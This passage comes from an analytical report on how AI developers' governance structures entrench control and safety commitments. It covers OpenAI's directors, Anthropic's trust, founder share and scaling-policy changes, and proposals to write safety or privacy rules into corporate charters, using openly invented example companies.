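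Suppose that delaying a model for three months would cost OpenAI $3 billion but give it time to fix a dangerous flaw. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $3 billion against the danger, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count the money as a loss to shareholders. They could still argue that the model should be released because the money would pay for safety research, or because a delay would let a more careless rival take the lead. Those are arguments about the mission, so a director who wants to release the model can usually find a permitted reason.

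Investors would find it hard to challenge such decisions. While the company is unlisted, only holders of at least 2 percent of the shares, worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, can sue over the balance directors strike. Even then, a court could overturn a balancing decision by informed and disinterested directors only if no person of sound judgment would approve it.

Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians can still do too much. The structure also leaves them plenty of room to neglect the mission, since all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Altman sits on both. The safety committee is a partial exception, because its chair cannot be a director of the company. Gioino reports that Altman selected the current board. The attorneys general can step in if the directors fail in their duty to the mission, but in a 2024 article Tallarita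 described such officials as too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits adequately.

Fried and Reiter think another crisis is unlikely in the next few years. OpenAI presumably chose its present directors partly because they would behave differently from the last ones, and those directors know that staff might leave again. Strong competitors also make it less useful for OpenAI alone to hold back. But Fried and Reiter expect the risk to rise in the long run, because nobody can predict who will hold these seats in twenty years.

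A share sale may test sooner whether the commitment can survive once it has a visible cost. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public but had not settled the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Fried told Gioino that if the structure depresses the share price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms.

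### What two cases can support

Fried and Reiter argue that two breakdowns out of two should worry investors, though they do not claim that guardians always fail. Even if the two companies had been chosen at random, this would be weak evidence, because with a true failure rate of only 22 percent, both would fail about 5 percent of the time. Guardians' record looks better when breakdowns are counted per year. By mid-2026 the two companies had operated with guardians for a combined total of about 32 years, an average of one breakdown every 16 years.

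Fried and Reiter's definition also keeps the sample small. They leave out companies such as Hershey, because the charitable trust that controls it needs its profits to support a school. They leave out Patagonia because it has no outside investors. Both exclusions are reasonable, since they isolate boards with a sharp conflict between mission and profit, but they also remove most of the cases in which mission control has worked quietly. Within the sample, success is harder to see than failure, because a board that talks its owner out of closing a factory produces no lawsuit or headlines.

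To show that guardians set back their own mission, one also has to ask what would have happened if they had done nothing.

| | What the directors wanted | What happened | Likely result if they had not acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | No sales in the West Bank | The licensee gained a permanent right to sell there | Sales continue under a renewable licence |
| OpenAI | A new chief executive | Altman returned and most directors left | Altman stays, with the same directors watching him |

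The Ben & Jerry's directors gave up a chance to end the sales later, but holding that power without using it would not have stopped any sales either. They also obtained promises of money for Palestinian farmers. Their action may have done little for their cause, but "the opposite of their mission" overstates the result. That description fits OpenAI better, because the directors there lost their seats and with them any chance to restrain Altman later. Without guardians, however, investors would have chosen OpenAI's board from the beginning, and it might never have tried to restrain him.

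Fried and Reiter acknowledge that OpenAI's directors may have dismissed Altman for reasons other than safety, and that Ben & Jerry's directors may have been pursuing personal politics. They answer that the damage was the same either way. That is true for investors, but motives matter to the second half of double trouble, which requires directors who were trying to serve the mission. If OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman because they thought he had misled them, ordinary directors might have done the same, and the episode mainly shows that this board handled a dismissal badly.

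Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers, but he does not say which side called him. This is a reason to read the paper's account with some care, especially as much of the Ben & Jerry's history comes from the two sides' court filings. His involvement does not make documents such as OpenAI's charter less reliable, and anyone can check them.

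Both boards also had broad discretion rather than fixed rules. Ben & Jerry's directors had to decide what the integrity of a brand required, and OpenAI's directors had to decide what would benefit humanity. No published rule committed either board to the step it took, so investors and staff could not plan for it. Gadinis (2026) describes structures like OpenAI's as entrenching discretion in "mission-committed hands" without dictating how it is used. The 2025 charter goes slightly further by specifying which interests directors must ignore, but it still does not specify when they must stop a release.

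## Anthropic: a trust that investors can remove and founders with a voting majority

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets people with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors. Unlike Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, it planned from the start for what would happen if these people did the job badly, and let a large enough majority of stockholders remove them. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public and gave its seven founders a majority of the general votes. Outside investors can no longer outvote the founders, which changes the arrangement that Fried and Reiter analysed in May.

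### How the trust chooses directors

Like OpenAI's for-profit arm, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to influence who balances its profits against its mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five members with no financial interest in the company.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which trustees run to achieve an aim, whereas most trusts hold property for particular people. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust's Class T stock pays nothing but lets it elect directors. At first the trust chose one of five directors, and its share was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money.

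By October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). But one of the four had been empty since May, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. The trust's three directors therefore could not have outvoted Amodei and the other two.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's share-sale filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The charter in force before the sale entitled them to advance notice of certain actions, which loops says included transferring a sufficiently capable model. This notice gave the trust's directors time to object, but the trustees had no veto.

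*Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*, a Bloomberg Government article by two academics, stresses that the trust exists to govern and not to collect profit. The OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI and loses money when OpenAI delays a profitable model, while Anthropic's trust loses nothing if Anthropic does the same. Its trustees are therefore freer to choose directors who would accept a delay, but also to make expensive mistakes.

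### The stockholders' override

The trust's designers called it an experiment and, in case it failed, let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they made the required majority rise as the trust gained power because the company would have learned more by then and would need fewer corrections, while more would be at stake.

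Like the slow amendment route in the earlier numerical example, the override leaves a way to correct mistakes. But investors hold that power, and the trust may have to act against their interests. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on AI Lab Watch, objects that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Trustees who know that investors can dismiss them may also choose directors whom investors will accept, and then investors never need to use the override.

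The terms were hard to check. On 7 October 2026, loops reported that the charter contained no override. The charter allowed the trust's stock to become ordinary shares only with the trust's consent and the approval of supermajorities of several classes of stock. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have restricted the trust's choice of directors.

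That secrecy made the trust a weaker commitment, whatever the terms were. An employee deciding whether to rely on it would want to know whether investors needed 60 or 90 percent of the votes to abolish it, and which shares counted.

Fried and Reiter saw the override as an advantage because they were worried about double trouble. In their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they judged Anthropic much less likely than OpenAI to suffer a meltdown like the one at Ben & Jerry's. The override worried the critics because they feared a trust that gives in to investors.

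### The share sale and the founder share

In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was preparing to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The details appeared on 26 October in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It describes five classes of stock:

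| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but at most 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
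| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Shareholders decide almost everything by general vote, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that issuing more stock cannot dilute the founder share. He quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

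Anthropic amended the filing several times. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an early November version added third-quarter results and new text about AI safety. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, left the voting rights on the cover almost unchanged. Trading began two days later, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the sale had closed. Investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion.

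The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their financial stake. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, and his other figures imply that together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of this holding, which would leave the seven with about 2 percent of the company and the same 50.1 percent of the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel's objection to founder control becomes stronger as the founders' stake falls. If the founders' control reduced Anthropic's value by $50 billion, they would lose about $5 billion today but about $1 billion after the gifts.

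A shareholder can also give shares away and keep the votes. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amodei votes the shares held by two charities.

### Who can overrule the trust now

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, with the employees presumably voting through their Class E stock. Outside investors can no longer overrule the trust on their own through any override that counts general votes, because together they hold less than half of those votes.

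OpenAI's employees forced their board to give in by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, employees would have a formal role in such a dispute. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei over a safety disagreement, the other founders and the staff might be able to overrule the trust without anyone resigning. Many employees joined for the company's mission, which could make them better judges of the trust than outside investors. But they also own shares, and a long delay to a model could cost them a lot of money.

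This changes Fried and Reiter's assessment but doesn't quite reverse it. Investors still have some protection, because people with large financial stakes can remove trustees who wreck the company. But investors now depend on the founders and staff to remove these trustees, and they have no comparable protection against the founders themselves.

The founders direct the founder share's votes by majority. If they cannot form one, the votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public shareholders decide. The share ends once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

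| Founders remaining | Founders needed to direct the 50.1% | Who decides general votes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | The founders, if four agree |
| 5 | 3 | The founders, if three agree |
| 3 | 2 | The founders, if two agree |
| 2 or fewer, for 90 days | The share has ended | Class A holders |

Near the end, two people could control a majority of the general votes at a company whose value passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading. But their share of the votes depends on particular people, as do the clauses triggered by a founder's departure, which did best in the comparison of recent IPOs.

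The trust's share has no end date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. If those who can overrule the trust lose that power then, Anthropic will have the kind of board Fried and Reiter warn about, with guardians whom nobody can remove. Earlier trustees will also have chosen the trustees serving by then.

Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is equipped to judge AI safety, and calls it a good governance body instead. The four trustees in late October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety, which Anthropic lists first among the fields of expertise it intends trustees to have. Trustees can still pick directors who know more about AI safety than they do, but they would have to recognise the right people.

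### What investors accepted

Jensen and Meckling's reasoning implies that investors who dislike an arrangement should pay less for the shares. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lower what investors would pay. The IPO in November showed no obvious sign of such a discount. Anthropic had estimated a price of $70 to $78 per share and sold at $83. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that trading opened at $111.50.

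Investors may still have applied a discount. This can't be ruled out, because nobody can observe what the shares would have cost with ordinary votes. Investors may also have wanted the founders in charge. The first day's price is better evidence that Anthropic could raise money with this structure than that investors approved of it.

Outsiders now have influence over Anthropic through money rather than votes. At the time of the sale, seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid about $26 billion for non-voting shares. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. By November, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

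In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Under Google's funding terms, a delay could lose Anthropic both sales and the money to train its next model. A founder with 50.1 percent of the votes can ignore shareholders' objections, but can less easily ignore the need to pay for chips.

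Tallarita made a similar point in 2023, when he warned about AI's need for capital. He returned to the subject in November, when he and Frazier discussed Anthropic's filing in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier 2026). Their discussion also covered what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Anthropic's spending commitments support his concern, although the cash from the sale gives it more room than most companies have to refuse an investor's terms.

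### The structure on the entrenchment index

None of the voting rights on the filing's cover earns a point on the E-index by itself. Anthropic's score therefore starts at zero, and the detailed terms of its charter, bylaws and pay agreements can only raise it. But even a full score would say little about how secure the founders are:

| Provision | What it would add at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Staggered board | Almost nothing, since a bidder cannot win any seat against the trust and the founders |
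| Limit on amending the bylaws | A restraint on the founders, who would otherwise have enough votes alone |
| Limit on amending the charter | The same restraint on the shareholder vote |
| Supermajority for mergers | No extra defence, since the founders can already vote down a merger |
| Poison pill | Almost nothing, since a buyer of every Class A share would have 49.9% of general votes |
| Golden parachute | A payment to executives who lose their jobs after a change of control |

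The two limits on amendments would have the opposite effect from the one the index assumes. If changing the bylaws took two-thirds of the general votes, the founders would need about a third of the Class A votes as well as their own special share. Public shareholders would gain some power to block them, yet the company would score a point for entrenchment.

Anthropic could score zero on the index and still be impossible to take over without the founders' agreement, whereas Calder Mills, the invented company with a score of four, could lose control of its board after two elections. Bebchuk and colleagues would not have scored Anthropic, because they left companies with two classes of voting shares out of their main analysis. The index also doesn't account for the trust, which chooses most of Anthropic's board but neither owns a meaningful stake nor runs the company.

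### Who can change a safety rule

The founder share protects the founders' votes, and the trust's share protects the trustees' right to choose directors. Neither protects a rule about when Anthropic must test a model or hold it back.

| What someone might want to change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| The safety policy | The board, or managers to whom it leaves the decision |
| The directors in the trust's seats | The trustees |
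| The other directors | The founders |
| The public benefit purpose in the charter | The board and shareholders, so normally the trust's directors and the founders must both agree |
| The trust's decisions | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

On the day trading began, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asked who gets to say no when Anthropic's mission and commercial interests conflict. For a model release, that power belongs to the managers and the board above them. *The Filing*, an unsigned post on thesythesis.ai, says the trustees can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. A bad review might embarrass the company into delaying a release, but it could not block one.

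A required testing period at Anthropic would last only as long as the people with power over the board wanted to keep it. Suppose the board shortens the period from three months to one. The change needs no shareholder vote, and Anthropic already revised its safety policy in 2026. If the trustees object, they can replace their directors with people who will restore the three months, but the model may be on sale before the new board meets. The founders and employees could also overrule the trust.

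The purpose in the charter is harder to change, because the trust's directors and the founders can each block an amendment. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A director could cite it to justify delaying a model or releasing it sooner. Anthropic's directors must also weigh shareholders' financial interests, which OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider in safety decisions.

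Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, says that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The company has plenty of mechanisms for deciding who holds power, but far fewer for deciding what those people must do when a model proves dangerous and a delay would be expensive.

Mowshowitz's reading of the filing suggests how the people who now hold that power would use it. He concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow development on its own, because it thinks the rest of the industry must slow down too. He also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and how much it would give up for safety. A company trying to sell shares has an obvious reason to play down what it would give up, so the filing may understate what the founders would sacrifice. If the filing is accurate on this point, their voting majority protects a decision not to pause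 alone as well as it would protect a decision to pause.

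## Writing policies into the charter: the proposal for self-binding corporations

Anthropic's board can shorten a testing period without asking shareholders because the safety policy is in neither the company's charter nor its bylaws. Most large companies also keep their rules of conduct outside those two documents. *Shadow Governance* (Nili and Hwang 2020) draws on more than 12,000 such documents from the websites of 1,500 US public companies, including codes of conduct, environmental policies and, at about 2 percent of companies, rules on luxury spending. Facebook's charter and bylaws together ran to 24 pages and contained almost nothing about how the company made decisions. Its sexual harassment policy, for example, was in a separate document.

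Shareholders have no formal power over these policies, although they can ask for changes. In 2013, shareholders of the oil company Hess proposed that it report its political spending. The proposal failed, but they tried again the next year and Hess agreed to disclose the information.

Nili and Hwang also interviewed directors and companies' chief lawyers, and reported that boards would not act against these policies, even where they could rewrite them immediately. Published policies were especially "sticky", because directors worried about how the public would react to a change. However, directors were describing their own behavior, and many of their examples were routine matters, such as meeting calendars and committee duties, where boards give up little by following the rule.

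### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covers decisions that could cost far more. In this version, which took effect in May 2025, the company publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon required stronger protection against misuse and theft. If the protection against theft was not ready, Anthropic would pause the training of any model at least as capable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces the promise to pause to the policy's first version in 2023.

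Anthropic dropped the general promise on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern models powerful enough to double the pace of AI progress:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
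- **Every competitor at that level is careful.** If all of them can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If even one careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post the same day. Its danger thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to establish that it was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. In the policy, Anthropic adds that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

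Anthropic had always been free to make this change. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, wrote in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, that the company had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast". Under the February text, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought best, as any company can. By July, the policy was in its ninth version.

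The old policy did affect Anthropic's behavior. The company credits it with speeding up work on filters against biological misuse, which it put in place in 2025 with what it considers a reasonable burden. Anthropic then rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where compliance might have been extremely burdensome. This suggests that the policy constrained the company mainly while compliance was manageable. But if Anthropic is right that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, a rule it could not change might have forced it to do harm.

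### Giving shareholders a right to sue

In *Self-Binding Corporations*, Aggarwal (2026) proposes that companies write substantive policies into their charters or bylaws, so that shareholders can sue the company or its executives for breaking them. His main example is Google, whose eleven-page charter allows "any lawful act or activity" and does not mention data privacy. If Google added specific privacy practices to its charter, its shareholders could sue when it misused people's data, which Aggarwal says they cannot do now. Delaware's *Caremark* doctrine already lets shareholders sue directors for serious failures to oversee compliance with the law, but it holds companies only to existing law. A charter clause could set a higher standard, and Aggarwal argues that Delaware law already permits such clauses.

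The idea has a long history. According to *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause*, early American charters typically listed narrow purposes, and shareholders could have any action outside the list voided. Over the nineteenth century, states gradually let companies write "any lawful business" instead, both because legislators had been using special charters to reward their allies and because powerful businesses wanted more freedom.

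Unlike a staggered board, Aggarwal's proposal gives shareholders a new claim against managers and leaves directors as easy to remove as before. The usual objection to entrenchment, that it frees managers from discipline, therefore has little force here. But the charter clause also commits the shareholders in advance. Even if most of them later want the company to break the rule, a single shareholder who disagrees can still sue the company.

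### A privacy clause, from drafting to lawsuit

Suppose Hollis Maps, an invented company with a navigation app, wants to promise users that it will not sell records of where they go. Its lawyers consider three drafts:

| Draft | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company shall respect its users' privacy. | It never goes out of date. | Managers can defend almost anything under it. |
| The company shall not sell users' GPS coordinates. | A judge can easily tell whether Hollis broke it. | It is useless once the app locates people by nearby wifi networks. |
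| The company shall not give another business records that reveal where a particular user has been, unless the user agreed within the past year. An outside auditor shall check this annually. | It covers new ways of tracking people. | The two sides can argue about what the records "reveal". |

The third draft is probably the best, because it specifies the result Hollis must avoid and leaves the choice of technology open. That approach works only if a court can tell whether the result has occurred. Anthropic's thresholds also described results, such as a model significantly helping someone build a weapon. Its own experts could not always tell whether a model had reached them because the tests were inconclusive, and a judge would have had to rely on the same tests.

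Hollis adopts the third draft. Four years later, its managers start selling "anonymous" journey records to a data broker for $40 million a year. The broker can identify many of the users, since a phone that leaves the same house every morning usually belongs to someone who lives there. If the public finds out, Hollis will lose $200 million through fines and departing users. If p is the chance of exposure in a given year, the expected gain to shareholders, in millions of dollars, is:

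40 − 200p

The sales are profitable whenever p is below 20 percent. If p is 10 percent, they are worth $20 million a year to shareholders. An investor with 5 percent of the shares would lose $1 million a year by stopping them, plus legal fees.

Investors who care only about money will therefore sue when exposure is likely or has already happened. By then they have a loss to recover, but the broker already has the data. The threat of such a suit could still deter executives who expect to pay damages themselves. However, Nili and Hwang note that Delaware companies can waive directors' liability for carelessness, so Hollis's shareholders might have to prove worse misconduct.

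Before the sales are exposed, a court order to stop them would do more good than damages. Someone who cares about privacy for its own sake might seek such an order. In 2016, a group of nuns bought shares in two gun makers and filed proposals asking them to research safer guns. A privacy group could buy a share in Hollis for a similar reason, but it would need the auditor's report to learn about the sales in time.

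Shareholders in early American companies often had a more practical reason to enforce the charter. Many were local merchants and farmers who depended on the company's services, so they suffered as customers if it strayed from its purpose. Most of Hollis's users, by contrast, own none of its shares, so Aggarwal's plan leaves enforcement largely to people who may profit from the breach. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI relied instead on guardians whom investors could not remove.

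### Why managers would agree

Aggarwal considers this the greatest challenge, because managers would expose themselves to lawsuits. He looks to the institutional investors that own large stakes in most big companies. They could vote for such clauses, press managers to support them and encourage other shareholders to propose them.

These investors have overcome managers' resistance before, most clearly in the campaign against staggered boards. That campaign gave them more power and, they believed, higher share prices. But at Hollis, they would be campaigning for a rule that costs them $20 million a year. Roe's account of how quickly companies abandoned their social commitments is another reason to doubt that investors would keep up the pressure.

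Managers have better reasons to agree to the clause when they need something in return. Hollis might adopt it at launch, when few people would trust an unknown app with their location. Managers may also accept a clause in order to settle a lawsuit. The retailer Hobby Lobby promised to adopt new import policies when it settled a US government lawsuit over smuggled artifacts, and a government could ask for a charter clause as part of a similar settlement.

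Shareholders could adopt the rule without managers' consent by putting it in the bylaws. But if the charter also lets the board amend the bylaws, as many charters do, the directors could repeal the rule.

### The cost of weak lawsuits

More rights to sue also mean more baseless lawsuits. If the privacy clause brings Hollis $12 million a year in extra business and each baseless suit costs $2 million to defend, six such suits in a year would use up the gain, even if Hollis won them all.

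Aggarwal answers that companies can limit themselves to policies whose benefits exceed their legal costs, and that Delaware's experienced judges would quickly dismiss frivolous claims. Most large Delaware companies already require shareholders to bring such suits in Delaware. Nili and Hwang report that the number of shareholder suits fell dramatically after companies adopted these requirements, though the requirements were aimed at duplicate suits in several states, not at weak ones. However, Rauterberg and Sanga (2025) explain in *Altering Rules* that Delaware forbids charters and bylaws that shift legal fees in suits over a company's internal affairs, so Hollis could not use its charter to make losing shareholders pay its legal fees.

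A precise clause lets a judge reject a bad claim early. But managers who are free to choose what goes into the charter can also pick promises they were certain to keep anyway. A charter full of such promises would attract few lawsuits and change little.

### Who can repeal the clause

Rauterberg and Sanga study "altering rules", which determine how a company can change its other rules. They ask who has to agree to a change and whom it binds. In their view, these rules do more than make changes easy or difficult, because they also determine how the people involved bargain. For Hollis, the choice looks like this:

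| Where Hollis puts the rule | Who must agree to change it |
|---|---|
| An ordinary policy | The board |
| The bylaws | A majority of shareholders, or the board alone if the charter allows it |
| The charter | The board and a majority of shareholders |
| A contract with a shareholder | Everyone who signed it |

Rauterberg and Sanga compare a board deciding alone to the dictator game in economics, in which one side chooses and the other has to accept the result. Anthropic's board was in roughly this position in February 2026. It had to consult the trust, but the decision was the board's.

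A charter amendment is closer to an ultimatum game. The board makes a proposal, and shareholders can only accept or reject it. Suppose repealing the privacy clause would raise Hollis's profits by $40 million a year. The board could propose repeal along with a pay plan that gives executives $30 million of that. Shareholders who care only about money would still gain $10 million by voting yes. In experiments, people often offer more than this to avoid rejection, but users would lose their privacy however managers and shareholders divided the $40 million.

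A charter clause lasts only as long as either the board or most shareholders want to keep it. It protects users from managers acting alone. But if selling the records is profitable enough, managers and shareholders can vote the clause out first, and then there is no breach for anyone to sue over.

A contract could be harder to escape. Hollis could sign one with a privacy charity that owns one share, promising not to sell the records without the charity's consent. In 2024, Delaware made it easier for boards to sign away their powers like this, after a court rejected an agreement that gave Ken Moelis a veto over almost every major decision at Moelis & Company, the investment bank he founded.

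Rauterberg and Sanga think the 2024 law was a mistake because it lets a board and one shareholder make a deal that affects all the others. Their paper *Rethinking Shareholder Contracting* also objects that the law leaves courts to deal with abuses afterwards, so nobody can be sure in advance which deals will hold. As one remedy, they suggest requiring approval from shareholders outside the contract, perhaps a majority or a third of them. Hollis's investors would then have to approve the promise once, at the start. After that, Hollis would need the charity's consent to drop it, and would have to rely on whoever runs the charity in twenty years to recognize if the promise has become a mistake.

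## Which arguments carry over to safety commitments

Hollis Maps could give a privacy charity a veto that remains in force after the company's current directors leave, and an AI developer could bind itself just as firmly to a rule about testing or delay. Whether the usual objections to entrenchment apply to such a rule depends on what the company made hard to change, who agreed to it, who can undo it and who benefits.

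| Case | What was hard to change | Who agreed | Who could undo it | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered boards from before 1985 | Directors' seats | Shareholders, who could not foresee the poison pill | Directors and shareholders together | Directors; the average effect on firm value was near zero |
| Massachusetts law of 1990 | Directors' seats | The legislature | Directors, by opting out | Shareholders of young, research-heavy companies, on one estimate |
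| Dual-class shares | A founder's votes | Investors who bought the shares | The founder | The founder, and perhaps other shareholders for about five years |
| Ben & Jerry's | Independent directors' seats and their say over the brand | Unilever | Supposedly nobody, in practice the owner | The Israeli licensee, and groups that Unilever promised to fund |
| OpenAI since 2025 | The Foundation's power to appoint directors and halt releases | OpenAI, after resistance from two attorneys general | OpenAI, if the attorneys general allow it | Too early to tell |
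| Anthropic since its share sale | The trust's right to choose directors, and the founders' votes | Earlier investors, then public buyers who could read the terms | Founders and employees (the trust); the founders (their votes) | The founders, who keep control; any gain to the public is unproven |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–2026 | Nothing, since it was an ordinary policy | Anthropic | The board | The public, through earlier filters against biological misuse |

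In every row but the last, the company or legislature protected somebody's power. The last row contains the only rule about conduct, and nobody had made that rule hard to change, so none of these cases shows how an AI developer behaves under an entrenched safety rule. The "who agreed" column also never lists the people a dangerous system would harm.

Most scholars in this dispute wrote about takeovers, so their arguments apply to safety commitments only if the premises hold there too. The applications to AI below are this report's inferences unless they are attributed to a named author.

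### A draft clause

Suppose Wrenfield, an invented AI developer, puts this in its charter before it sells shares to the public:

> Wrenfield shall not release a new frontier model until an outside tester has examined it for catastrophic dangers and published the findings. The board may add requirements by simple majority. Weakening this clause requires two thirds of all shareholder votes. The clause expires after five years unless shareholders renew it.

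The clause requires a test but sets no pass mark, so Wrenfield's board could read an alarming report and release the model anyway, though it would have to do so in public. A pass mark would prevent that, but pass marks go out of date faster than any other part of a safety policy, and this one would be written into the charter.

### Shelter for poor managers

Easterbrook and Fischel's objection applies only if a defence makes managers harder to remove, and Wrenfield's clause does not do that. Shareholders can still vote out every director at the next annual meeting, and a bidder can still buy the company. The bidder would inherit the clause and might pay less because of it, but the old managers' jobs would be no safer. At most, the clause gives managers an excuse, since a chief executive whose model is late for other reasons could blame the tester. Shareholders could check that claim if the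 test dates were published.

The entrenchment objection does apply to the structures developers have built, because those structures protect the people in charge. That protection may still help safety in some cases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. Amodei's essay announcing the pause appeared on 30 November, ten days after the share sale closed. A chief executive who feared a hostile bid might not have dared to announce a pause so soon after the sale. But the founders' votes would equally protect a chief executive who released a model too early.

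### What share prices leave out

Both sides of the staggered-board debate used Tobin's Q to measure success. That works if most of the gains and losses from what a company does fall on its shareholders, but with a dangerous AI system they would not.

Suppose skipping the outside test would let Wrenfield release a model three months sooner and earn $2 billion more. It would also add a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs $500 billion. Wrenfield has $50 billion and can pay no more than that.

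- Shareholders gain $2 billion and lose 1 percent of $50 billion, so they come out $1.5 billion ahead.
- Outsiders lose 1 percent of the remaining $450 billion, or $4.5 billion.
- Everyone together is $3 billion worse off.

A clause that prevents the early release lowers Wrenfield's value by $1.5 billion and is still worth having, so a study showing that safety clauses reduce Tobin's Q would not show that they are a mistake. A popular argument for binding commitments fails for the same reason. The gains in company value that Daines and colleagues found in Massachusetts do not show that protected companies treat outsiders better.

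Critics of binding commitments can fairly reply that setting share prices aside leaves no way to measure whether a rule works. Anyone can defend a costly rule by pointing to a disaster that did not happen. Share prices are a poor measure of safety, but anyone who rejects them needs other evidence that the rule prevents harm. The "1 percent" in the example is not such evidence, because the number is invented.

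### Companies that choose their own rules

The endogeneity problem applies fully to AI safety commitments, and it is harder to address because there are so few AI developers. Simply comparing companies that have dual-class shares with those that don't can be misleading. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that dual-class technology companies listed since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class technology companies trailed comparable shares by 2.4 points. The extra votes probably caused little of that difference, since founders can most easily insist on them when investors are very eager to buy.

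A developer that volunteers for outside tests probably employs careful people already. If it then has a good safety record, the clause requiring those tests may not be the cause. Anthropic's pause in November came nine months after it dropped its general promise to pause. If that promise had still been in force and written into the charter, most observers would have credited it for the pause.

The bias could also go in the opposite direction if the least trusted developers adopt clauses to reassure outsiders. To avoid such bias, researchers would need to study companies that did not choose their rules, as in Massachusetts. New laws may make this possible. Anthropic notes that governments, including those of California and New York, have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Studies of those laws could show the effects of compulsory publication,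 but not of making a rule hard to repeal.

### How fast safety rules go out of date

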